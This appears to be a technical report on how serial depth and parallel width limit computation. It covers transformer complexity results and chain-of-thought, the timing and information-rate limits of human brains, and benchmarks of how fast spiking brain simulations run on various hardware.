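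Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that transformers with log precision can solve only problems in TC0, a class inside NC. Log precision means that the number of bits in each internal number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input size, with a number of gates that grows as a power of that size. The circuits can include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1.

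*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows how such a proof works. It proves that a TC0 circuit can compute each part of a transformer: the embedding that turns tokens into numbers, the attention mechanism that combines information from different tokens, the activation block and the output stage. Since a transformer stacks a fixed number of these parts, the circuit for the whole transformer also has a fixed depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical, so better number formats are unlikely to remove the limit.

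If TC0 is smaller than P, as most researchers believe, no transformer of this kind can solve the circuit value problem for circuits of every size in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any network that people can train at massive scale, because such training requires so much parallelism. The theorem is about growing inputs, however, so it implies little about any one task of fixed size. It doesn't rule out a hundred-layer network following a chain of dozens of steps.

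A transformer can get more depth through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes intermediate steps as text and reads them back before it answers. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, so a hundred-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens goes through a million layers in order. Liu and colleagues cite proofs from 2024, by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal, that this lets a transformer solve problems outside TC0. For example, it can solve the circuit value problem by writing the value of one gate per token and looking up the earlier values that feed each new gate. A circuit of a million gates then takes about a million tokens, which the model has to write one after another.

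Repetition alone does not guarantee serial depth. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, refines random noise over many passes, one after another. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network doing the refining is in TC0, the whole procedure stays in TC0 even with infinitely many passes, because it converges so quickly that a fixed number of passes comes close enough to the final answer. They also cite consistent results from other researchers. In one experiment, image quality stopped improving at about 300 passes, and in another, a language model did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an output whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem, so it doesn't rule out serial depth in other designs that refine their answers repeatedly.

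The serial scaling hypothesis goes further than the theorems. It holds that progress on many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning, physical prediction and sequential decisions, requires more serial steps, not only more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by others in support. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the gains from voting levelled off, while longer chains kept improving the results until the model reached its context limit. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had roughly 100 times as many weights.

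These are good reasons to think that current systems benefit from depth, but weaker reasons to think that the tasks require it. Majority voting uses width poorly because the separate attempts share nothing until the end, and a better parallel method might close some of the gap. The theoretical argument about mathematics applies to word problems in general, which are as hard as the circuit value problem because they can describe any circuit, but a typical school problem has only a few steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case and that a parallel method may handle most cases people meet in practice.

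### Could fast hardware use algorithms that brains cannot?

Brains have slow parts, so they could only evolve algorithms with few sequential steps, a restriction computers don't have. An exchange in the comments on Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) concerns whether this gives computers access to better ways of thinking.

Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for its size and energy supply. He accepts that it is about a million times slower than a computer, but thinks this speed is sensible. He estimates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would need 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He points out that people recognise images and do other complex tasks in a dozen to a hundred steps, and infers that the brain's circuits have nearly the minimum depth. If so, the fastest possible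 minds would have to be brain-like, and no AI could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware.

The main objection almost certainly came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Cannell refers elsewhere in the thread to his exchange with Byrnes, and the objection matches Byrnes's later writing. The commenter imagines an image-processing algorithm that uses far fewer operations in total but needs 1,000 of them in sequence. Evolution would never have found it, because at the ten milliseconds Cannell allows per step, recognising a predator would take ten seconds. The brain's shallow circuits are therefore no evidence that such an algorithm doesn't exist. AI researchers haven't found one either, but they took the idea of neural networks from the brain, so their search wasn't independent. The commenter finds it plausible that long chains of sequential steps add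 little to image processing, but is less willing to assume the same of reasoning or planning.

Cannell replied that counting operations leaves out the energy used to move data. Parallel designs that keep each piece of data next to the circuit that uses it avoid most of this energy use, and Cannell expects them to use less energy overall even where they do more operations. In his example of a brain-sized network on a graphics processor, moving all the connection weights from memory to the chip once would take nearly 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and Cannell estimates that these amount to 10,000 times less data.

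Two physicists in the thread disputed his theory of wire energy. He treats this energy as a fundamental limit, while they calculate it from the charge a wire holds, which implies that lower voltages would reduce it considerably. At one volt, the two methods give nearly the same answer, about 70 to 80 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, so the disagreement matters more for future hardware than for present chips.

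The commenter answered with a simpler case. A processor that must compute the sine of a number in two clock cycles needs an enormous lookup table. With ten cycles it can do a little arithmetic first and use a smaller table, and with 200 it needs hardly any memory. Here the serial version avoids moving data. Perhaps the brain stores and moves so much information only because it has no time to recompute it. An AI might combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one for the parts that benefit. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a post by Byrnes, suggests that the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow signals. If this conjecture is right, faster wiring would make much of the brain's width unnecessary.

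Which side is right about a given algorithm seems to depend on how much stored information each step needs. The squaring puzzle works on a number of about 250 bytes, which is stored right beside the arithmetic circuits, so Cannell's argument about wires hardly applies. It would apply fully to a long chain of reasoning that had to consult a brain-sized store of knowledge at every step. Such a chain would also be delayed whenever it had to fetch one item to find the address of the next. Cannell accepts that the brain is probably very inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers, which need many steps and little memory. Neither side offers an example of a deep algorithm for vision, planning or reasoning that beats the shallow ones.

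Cannell also draws a stronger conclusion about speed in the *Brain Efficiency* comments. He argues that a single graphics processor has roughly enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but only about a thousandth of the memory. A thousand processors together can hold the network and run a thousand copies of the same mind at about human speed. A million, he says, would give a million copies and no increase in speed. The time needed to read memory explains why a thousand processors would run each copy at only about human speed. A processor that takes several milliseconds to read its whole memory can use every weight it stores only a hundred or so times a second. But if ten times as many processors shared one copy of the network, each would hold a tenth of the weights and could read them in a tenth of the time. The theory of depth doesn't rule this out, and adding processors would keep increasing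 the speed until messages between them took longer than reading the weights.

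## Measurements of brains: how many steps and how much width they use

People can name a picture of a familiar object about half a second after seeing it. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so the brain has time for only about a hundred responses in a row. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, made this argument in 1982. We can use it to estimate the maximum depth of the brain's computation in a quick task, even though nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses.

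### The hundred-step argument

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, apply the argument to naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun. People do either task in about half a second, or a hundred steps of five milliseconds. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general. They conclude that any realistic model of these abilities must finish in about a hundred steps, and so must do a great deal in each step.

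Slow neurons also can't send each other much information in the time available. A neuron that fires at most 100 times a second sends between zero and ten spikes in a tenth of a second, so a receiver that only counts spikes can distinguish 11 messages, or about 3.5 bits. Feldman and colleagues inferred that neurons don't pass complex structures to each other and that the critical information must lie in the connections. This idea gave "connectionist models" their name, which McClelland (1988) traces to Feldman's papers of 1981 and 1982.

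One of their examples is a network of 26 units and 138 links for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. Some units represent the position of a corner or line, and two represent the whole cube, one for each way of seeing it. Compatible units excite each other and incompatible ones inhibit each other, so the network settles into one consistent interpretation. Settling takes more than one round of updates. A single processor as slow as a neuron would need 130 milliseconds per round to update all 26 units, but the units can finish a round in five milliseconds by working in parallel.

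In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart used the hundred-step limit to argue against the view, held by many cognitive scientists, that the mind is a program whose hardware doesn't matter. An engineer could build a serial computer out of neuron-like parts, he wrote, but it would be too slow for all but the simplest mental processes. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, still trace connectionism to the observation that large networks of simple units can solve some complex tasks in "a modest number of sequential steps".

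The brain's width is also limited. Feldman and colleagues point out that an algorithm for vision can't have a separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. A million points make half a trillion pairs, several times the number of neurons in the brain.

A computation that is a hundred steps deep and very wide suits parallel hardware well. If synchronization takes a microsecond per step, it adds a total of a tenth of a millisecond, or 1/5,000 of the time a person takes. With enough processors and enough memory bandwidth to supply them, a supercomputer could be thousands of times faster than a brain at these tasks.

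### Spotting an animal in 150 milliseconds

Reaction times include the time it takes to move a hand. To time visual processing alone, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people new photographs for 20 milliseconds each, asked them to respond only if they saw an animal, and recorded electrical activity from their brains. The signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the flash. The participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds, so about two-thirds of the median reaction time came after the brain had begun to tell the pictures apart.

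Signals pass through roughly ten synaptic stages between the retina and the brain areas that recognise objects, with about 15 milliseconds for each stage. A neuron firing 50 times a second produces one spike every 20 milliseconds, so each stage has to work with about one spike, or none, from each of its inputs. The number of active inputs can still convey a graded signal, but this requires many neurons.

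Practice doesn't make the process faster. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks. The participants then categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the number of stages can't be compressed. The result also makes it unlikely that people rely on stored answers for particular pictures, as a lookup table would. They do rely on a lifetime of learning what animals look like, and the 150 milliseconds don't include the computation that learning required.

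In 2019, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues studied pictures that monkeys recognised well but feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, often got wrong. Activity that identified the object appeared in the monkeys' visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for easier ones, probably because of recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through neurons that have already handled them. Artificial networks with loops and feedforward networks with many more layers both predicted the late activity better than ordinary feedforward networks did. This suggests that a brain can use loops to add processing steps without adding neurons.

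### How long is a step?

The number of steps in a task depends on how long each step takes, and there are several reasonable choices.

| Time per step | Spotting an animal (150 ms) | Naming a picture (500 ms) | An hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms (fastest chemical synapse) | 150 | 500 | 3.6 million |
| 5 ms (Feldman's estimate, roughly) | 30 | 100 | 720,000 |
| 15 ms (one stage of the visual pathway) | 10 | 33 | 240,000 |

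Each step takes longer than crossing a synapse, because the receiving neuron also needs time to add up its inputs and the spike has to travel along the axon. Thin, uninsulated axons carry spikes at around one metre per second or less, while the thickest insulated ones reach about 100 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 10 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres, so a chain of neurons in distant regions can complete fewer steps in the same time than a chain of neighbouring neurons.

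The brain has no clock, so a neuron can respond to the first spikes that reach it while others are still on their way. Successive stages therefore overlap, and dividing the total time by the time per step gives only a rough estimate of the depth.

Some researchers think a single neural step does more than the early connectionists assumed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) reports that a single optic nerve fibre can signal the appearance of its preferred feature with one-millisecond precision, and estimates that a typical spike carries about two bits of information. Feldman and colleagues had thought neurons were too noisy to use such fine timing. Precise timing lets a neuron send more information in each message, though it doesn't by itself add steps.

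Dendrites may add steps. A branch can combine its own inputs and, if they are strong enough, produce a local pulse before the cell body combines the results from all the branches. One spike can then result from two or more operations in sequence. The number of steps needed to add up inputs also depends on the hardware. A neuron sums 10,000 inputs in one response, whereas circuits that add numbers in pairs need 14 rounds.

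The brain takes far fewer sequential steps than a computer can in the same time. Even if each neural step contained ten smaller ones, the brain would take only about a thousand steps in the half second it needs to name a picture. A processor core that completes a billion dependent steps per second would complete 500 million in that time.

### How many neurons are active at once

If the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex average one spike a second, about 16 million of them, or one in a thousand, fire in any given millisecond. Peter Lennie argued in 2003 that spikes use so much energy that the cortex can keep only a small share of its neurons highly active at the same time.

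Suppose the energy supply allows an average of one spike per neuron per second, and a busy neuron fires 50 times a second. Then at most 2% of cortical neurons, or 320 million, can be busy, even if all the others are silent. At an average of 0.1 spikes a second, the low end of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, the limit falls to 0.2%, or 32 million.

If width means the number of neurons firing, the width that a brain uses at any moment is therefore far below its neuron count. But silent neurons still add up their inputs all the time, and a neuron's silence can signal to its receivers that some feature is absent. An emulator can save work by skipping neurons that receive no input, but it still has to store their state.

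### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister study the brain's capacity by estimating how much information, in bits, a person's behaviour contains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count only differences that matter to the task, so they include which key a typist presses but not how hard.

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
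|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, about 1 bit each | 28–45 |

The figure is only one bit per letter because English is predictable. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Zheng and Meister average over many activities and arrive at a rate on the order of 10 bits a second.

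The senses take in far more information than the roughly ten bits a second that people express in behavior. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Using a round figure of a billion for the senses, they get a ratio of 100 million between sensory input and behavior, which they call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

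The ratio depends heavily on where one measures. The retina compresses the signal before sending it on, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. *Vision* (2025) uses about one megabyte a second, or 8 million bits, for the same signal and says that people can recognise about 40 bits a second of it. That makes the ratio 200,000, which is still large but 500 times smaller than the earlier figure. The rate for speech also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives estimates of about 39 bits a second for sounds and about 13 for words.

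The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the billion bits include every change in light that the cones could register, useful or not, while the ten bits include only information relevant to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) therefore treats the ten bits as a rate of task-relevant information, not a measure of everything a person's body does.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing, but that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a far higher rate. For cognitive tasks, Angle describes an apparent limit of less than 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, although he wrote it for Paradromics, a brain implant company with an interest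 in the limit being higher.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the kittens learned the new range of angles perfectly, they gained only about two bits. The calculation is a reasonable answer to the claim that people unconsciously store vast amounts of visual detail, but it doesn't address the control of balance and movement.

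A brain can also do a lot of computing while producing little output. A chess player who chooses among 32 equally likely moves produces five bits, whether the choice takes a second or an hour. In the time-lock puzzle, a more extreme case, a billion squarings yield a key of only about 250 bytes. An AI system could match a person's ten bits a second and still need an enormous amount of computation to choose the right bits.

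### One decision at a time

When people have to respond to two signals in quick succession, the second response comes late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and it suggests that some stage of decision-making can handle only one decision at a time. Zheng and Meister also note that people at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

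Perception, by contrast, is highly parallel. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and every module analyses its own patch of the scene simultaneously. The brain therefore uses great width to see, but doesn't seem to use it to pursue many thoughts at once. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between input and output would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and he called their inability to do so a deep mystery.

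A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain it. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple decisions. AlexNet, an artificial network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 650,000 units, about as many as the neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. By this count, the brain has room for many such circuits.

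One explanation Zheng and Meister consider is that human thought inherited the design of the first brains, which steered a body that can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. They also suggest that laboratory tasks are too simple to reveal what the neurons do. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, each with its own mix of looking, remembering and moving, and much of the brain may be busy switching between them. Both ideas are speculative, but if the second is right, the 2,000-neuron circuit is a poor guide to what a decision requires outside the laboratory.

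The hundred-step limit applies only to quick acts, because each thought can build on the one before, much as a transformer gains depth by writing out its reasoning. An hour spent debugging a program has room for 7,200 half-second acts, or about 720,000 neural steps. Some of those steps go to rereading and dead ends, so the problem itself may need fewer. Still, people's speed at recognising animals is no evidence that a shallow machine could plan or debug as well as they do.

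### Time is not work

Timing data put an upper limit on depth but provide very little information about total work. For example, the ten slow cooks in the sandwich shop needed only one minute more to make ten sandwiches than to make one.

Likewise, the brain's total work can't be inferred from the 150 milliseconds it takes to spot an animal. If the task has ten stages, it takes 10,000 neural responses when a thousand neurons contribute at each stage, and a billion when a hundred million do. Both would take the same time, because the neurons in each stage work in parallel. Estimates of total work therefore have to start from counts of neurons, synapses and spikes, or from artificial systems that perform the same task.

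## Simulation experiments: how fast modelled brain tissue runs

In 2018, the fastest published simulation of a small patch of cortex took nearly two seconds to model one second of activity. By 2026, four AI processors could do it in 44 milliseconds. Models of a whole human brain still run much more slowly than the brain does, even on very large supercomputers.

Researchers usually report speed as a real-time factor. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, define this as the time the computer takes divided by the biological time the model covers. A model with a factor of 2 runs at half the speed of real tissue, and one with a factor of 0.5 runs at twice the speed of real tissue.

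### The simulation cycle

A simulator that uses many processors gives each one a share of the neurons and repeats a cycle of computation. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into four phases. In the *update* phase, each processor computes new voltages for its own neurons and records which ones fire. In the *collocate* phase, it packs the identification numbers of those neurons into a compact list. In the *communicate* phase, the processors exchange their lists. In the *deliver* phase, each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron on the lists it received and adds their weights to the inputs of the receiving neurons.

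Spikes take time to arrive, so the simulator has to store each spike's weight until then. Many simulators give each neuron a row of memory slots, one for each upcoming time step. If the steps are 0.1 milliseconds long and a spike needs 1.5 milliseconds to arrive, its weight goes into the slot 15 steps ahead. In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023) instead keep spikes in a queue, where each spike's age goes up by one at every step. When its age matches the delay of a group of connections, the graphics processor (GPU) delivers the spike to that group.

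The shortest delay in the model determines how often the processors must exchange spikes. If every spike takes at least one millisecond to reach another neuron, the processors cannot affect each other within that time, so they can work independently for one millisecond of simulated time between exchanges. This makes 1,000 exchanges per simulated second. If the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, they need 10,000.

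This limits the speed of the simulation. In the earlier example with one-millisecond rounds, a microsecond of synchronizing per round kept the machine below 1,000 times biological speed. With a shortest delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the same microsecond would keep it below 100 times. Schöfmann and colleagues say that modellers aspire to a hundredfold speedup. At that speed, with the same 0.1-millisecond delay, all four phases would have to fit into one microsecond, slightly less than one hop across LineShine's network takes.

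### A square millimetre of cortex

Most speed comparisons use the cortical microcircuit, a model by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface. It has 77,169 neurons with an average of 3,880 synapses each, or about 300 million synapses. It uses the same simple kind of neuron as CerebroSim. The neurons fire 3.2 times a second on average, so a time step of 0.1 milliseconds contains about 25 spikes and 96,000 synaptic events.

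The model draws its delays at random from bell curves, with averages of 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory neurons and 0.75 for inhibitory ones. The shortest delay allowed is 0.1 milliseconds, the length of one time step, so the processors have to exchange spikes at every step. This minimum is a modelling choice, not a measurement of the fastest synapse. A minimum of 0.5 milliseconds would require a fifth as many exchanges.

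These are the best results for several kinds of hardware as of October 2026:

| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards of processors designed for spiking networks | 2019 | 1.00 | 1× |
| Two server nodes with 256 CPU cores in total | 2021 | 0.53 | 1.9× |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 3.7× |
| neuroAIx, 35 boards of FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) | 2023 | 0.05 | 20× |
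| Four Graphcore IPUs (AI processors with memory beside each core) | 2026 | 0.044 | 22.7× |

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Schöfmann and colleagues list the GPU simulation as using random background spikes and the other four as using a constant current, which takes less computation. For the CPU result, Kurth and colleagues give 0.53 in their table but 0.59 in their text. The IPU timing also leaves out the time spent copying spikes to another computer for analysis, which is standard practice in these comparisons.

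The real-time factor also excludes the time to set up a model. The IPU simulator needed about 130 seconds to build its table of connections, but only 40 seconds to simulate 15 minutes of activity. It can save the table for later runs, so setup time matters most to researchers who keep changing the connections. On FPGAs, even a new neuron model can require engineers to generate a new circuit design.

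The IPU's advantage is that each of its 1,472 cores has 624 kilobytes of memory right beside it and can reach any part of that memory in six clock cycles. A fetch from main memory typically takes about a hundred, so a conventional processor running this model spends most of its time waiting for data. Clock speed doesn't explain the ranking, because the IPU runs at 1.85 gigahertz, which is ordinary for a modern chip.

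Kurth and colleagues' experiments on a 128-core server show the same dependence on memory. When they filled one processor core by core, speed rose in proportion to the number of cores up to 32, and faster than that between 32 and 64. When they spread the work across the whole server so that each active core had a cache (a small, fast memory) to itself, the speedup exceeded the number of cores almost from the start. It dropped suddenly at the 33rd core, the first that had to share a cache. In this arrangement, 64 cores were enough to run the simulation faster than real time. Adding a second server made it about 1.3 times as fast, according to the figures in their table.

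### Matching biology with slow processors

SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, uses many slow cores rather than a few fast ones. Each core runs at about 200 megahertz, roughly a tenth of the speed of an ordinary processor, but the 12 boards in the table hold 10,368 of them. Each chip also has a router that can send one small packet to many destinations, much as an axon carries one spike to many synapses.

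Running many cores in parallel did not help until the programmers divided the work well among them. In an earlier version from 2018, each core handled up to 80 neurons and every spike that reached them. Some cores received more than 300 packets per step from simulated background activity alone. So that every core would finish on time, the programmers allowed 400,000 clock cycles for each 0.1-millisecond step, which made the simulation 20 times slower than biology.

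In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) removed the slowdown by assigning different jobs, such as updating neurons and processing incoming spikes, to different groups of cores. The machine then simulated ten seconds of activity in ten seconds, and it also ran in real time during several 12-hour simulations.

Rhodes and colleagues distinguish finishing every time step on schedule from keeping pace only on average. In one stretch of activity, the microcircuit averaged about 25 spikes per step, but the peaks reached 55 from excitatory neurons and 38 from inhibitory ones. A simulator that can only just handle the average falls behind at each peak and catches up later. These delays don't matter to a scientist who reads the results after the run, but a robot needs each response on time. The real-time factor measures average speed, so it may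 not reveal them.

### Why eight processors were slower than four

Schöfmann and colleagues reached 22.7 times biological speed with four IPUs, the smallest number with enough memory to hold the microcircuit. With eight, their best speed was 15.6 times biological speed.

Their program arranges the 5,888 cores of four IPUs in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. Each row has its own group of sending neurons, and each column has its own group of receiving neurons. Each core stores the synapses from its row's senders to its column's receivers, so it needs only its own row's list of spikes. After the spikes are delivered, the 16 cores in each column add up their partial results to give each neuron its complete input.

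At 22.7 times biological speed, one step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 clock cycles. In that time the average core updates only 13 neurons and delivers only 16 synaptic events. Much of the step goes to looking up synapses, moving data and waiting. Neuron updates take the least time of the four phases.

Uneven loads add to the waiting. Each core runs six threads, which are separate streams of instructions that take turns. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the average thread delivers 2.7 synaptic events per step, while the busiest delivers about 18. No thread can start the next step until the busiest has finished. Other groupings of the cores make the loads more even, but each thread then has to search through more spikes.

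With eight IPUs, the average core has only six or seven neurons and eight synaptic events per step, yet each step takes 6.4 microseconds instead of 4.4. If all of the original work had divided perfectly, each step would have taken 2.2 microseconds. The larger machine must therefore have added between 2 and 4.2 microseconds of overhead to every step, depending on how much of the work divided.

Schöfmann and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to communication. The microcircuit needs so little computation that using a compact machine with short communication paths helps more than adding cores. Amdahl's law alone would predict a smaller gain but not a slowdown, because it leaves out communication time, which increases with the size of the machine.

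More IPUs may still help with models that need more computing per neuron or have mostly local connections. Larger models will also need the additional IPUs' memory. At seven bytes per synapse, the microcircuit's connections take up about 2.1 of the roughly 3.6 gigabytes on four IPUs. The next largest standard models have at least ten times as many neurons, so they would need many more chips and longer communication paths.

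### Analogue chips

An analogue chip models each neuron with a small electrical circuit, without using time steps. The circuit's voltage follows the same kind of equation as the neuron's voltage, but changes faster. All the circuits run at once, so the chip is as parallel as the network it models.

A chip that does not time-multiplex its circuits can only simulate as many neurons and synapses as it physically contains. BrainScaleS-2, an accelerated chip of this kind, has 256 synapses for each neuron circuit and 131,072 in total. A microcircuit neuron with 3,880 inputs would need the synapses of more than 15 such circuits, and Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the whole microcircuit would take over 2,000 chips. Spikes would have to travel between chips, and they would have to arrive sooner than in biology because the neurons run faster.

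Some digital chips designed for spiking networks, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, similarly restrict the precision of synaptic weights and the choice of delays and neuron models. This is one reason researchers keep returning to general-purpose processors, even though these were not built for spikes.

### From a patch to a whole brain

Simulations slow down well before they reach the size of a human brain. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, timed a model of 32 areas of macaque visual cortex, each represented by a one-square-millimetre patch. The model has about 80 times as many synapses as the microcircuit and ran about 15 times slower than biology on 32 GPUs, one per area. These GPUs were older and slower than the one in the microcircuit table, so size explains only part of the difference.

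The first runs with more than a billion neurons were even slower. In 2013, researchers used 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.86 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports in its survey of earlier simulations that one second of activity took 41 minutes to simulate.

A later model on the same computer had three times as many neurons but ran nearly eight times faster on fewer nodes. It connected neurons according to their distance, and its program gave each processor one tile of the cortical sheet, so most messages probably travelled only between neighbouring processors.

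The Digital Brain, from Fudan University in Shanghai, was the first of the simulations in the table below to reach 86 billion neurons. Lu, Du and colleagues based its large-scale wiring on scans of one of the authors and ran it on 14,012 GPUs (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022).

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
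| K computer (2013) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,481 |
| K computer (2019) | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 118.8 |

The Digital Brain's speed depends on how often its neurons fire. One simulated second took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The running time less than doubled while the number of spikes more than quadrupled. A straight line through these points suggests that a simulated second would take 45 to 50 seconds even if almost no neurons fired. Using a realistic firing rate would therefore not bring the simulation close to biological speed, although real neurons probably fire less than 7 times a second on average.

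Each idealised lane in the theory updates one neuron per clock cycle. At a firing rate of 7 spikes a second, each GPU in the Digital Brain completes about 94 million neuron updates a second, or one every 12 cycles of its 1.1-gigahertz clock. It also delivers about 370 million synaptic events a second, or one every three cycles. A GPU with thousands of arithmetic circuits therefore does less than a single ideal lane could.

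Lu and colleagues blame memory access and communication for the gap. Because spikes are sparse, a GPU has to fetch small pieces of data from scattered addresses, which prevents it from using its full memory bandwidth. All the GPUs must also wait for the slowest one at every step. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the brain's wiring with an artificial pattern in which each block of tissue connected to only two neighbours. The simulation ran much faster with the same number of neurons, inputs per neuron and GPUs. Placing neurons that communicate heavily on the same GPU also helped, but less than the artificial wiring did.

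The Digital Brain still has far higher throughput than the four IPUs, at about 5 trillion synaptic events per second of computer time compared with about 22 billion. But its network is so much larger that, relative to biological time, it runs nearly 1,500 times slower than the IPUs.

### Weak scaling and strong scaling

Supercomputer researchers often report a model's scaling efficiency as well as its speed. In a weak-scaling test, they enlarge the model in proportion to the machine, so each processor keeps the same amount of work and the running time ideally stays constant. In a strong-scaling test, they run the same model on a larger machine, and doubling the number of processors ideally halves the running time.

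CerebroSim, the human-sized network on the LineShine supercomputer, does well on both tests. Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the model along with it. The main simulation took about 10% longer, an efficiency of 91%. Including the time to set up the model and finish the run, the efficiency was 77%.

Strong-scaling tests of the whole-brain model started on 4,608 nodes, the fewest that could hold it. Four times as many nodes ran it almost 3.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 94%. A half-sized model scaled nearly as well from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but the next doubling made it only about 1.5 times as fast because each processor had too little computing to do while messages were travelling. At that point each node held half as much of the model as in the largest whole-brain run, so doubling the machine again for the whole brain would probably bring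 a similarly reduced gain.

The microcircuit ran slower when the number of IPUs doubled, while CerebroSim achieved an almost ideal speedup with four times as many nodes. This is mostly because CerebroSim gives each core more work, with about 7,700 neurons per core in its largest run, compared with 13 per core on the four IPUs. At 13 neurons per core, a human brain would need 6.6 billion cores, and many of their messages would have to travel much farther.

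CerebroSim also uses delays to schedule messages. A message has an average of 76 time steps to arrive, but the most urgent have only one. The program sends urgent messages first and lets the others travel while the processors compute. It combines messages going the same way, because the average message is only 357 bytes and the network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. These techniques, together with sending spikes only where they are needed, improved performance by 59% to 262% over standard communication methods.

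CerebroSim could be this efficient and still run much slower than a brain, because a program that takes longer over each step has more time to hide its communication. Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computing in the weak-scaling test but don't say how much biological time the model covered, so a real-time factor can't be calculated from their results.

The program sustained a reported 24.44 quadrillion FLOP/s, about 1.1% of the combined peak of the nodes it used, which is about 2,220 quadrillion FLOP/s. Much of the work is looking up connections and moving data, which FLOP/s does not measure.

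Building the network can also limit large simulations. Golosio and colleagues simulated networks on up to 1,024 GPUs. For larger machines, they had only four processes build their shares of the network, as though all the others existed. This gives an estimate of memory use and construction time without the full machine, but it doesn't test how fast the finished network would run, because the four processes never exchange spikes with the missing ones.

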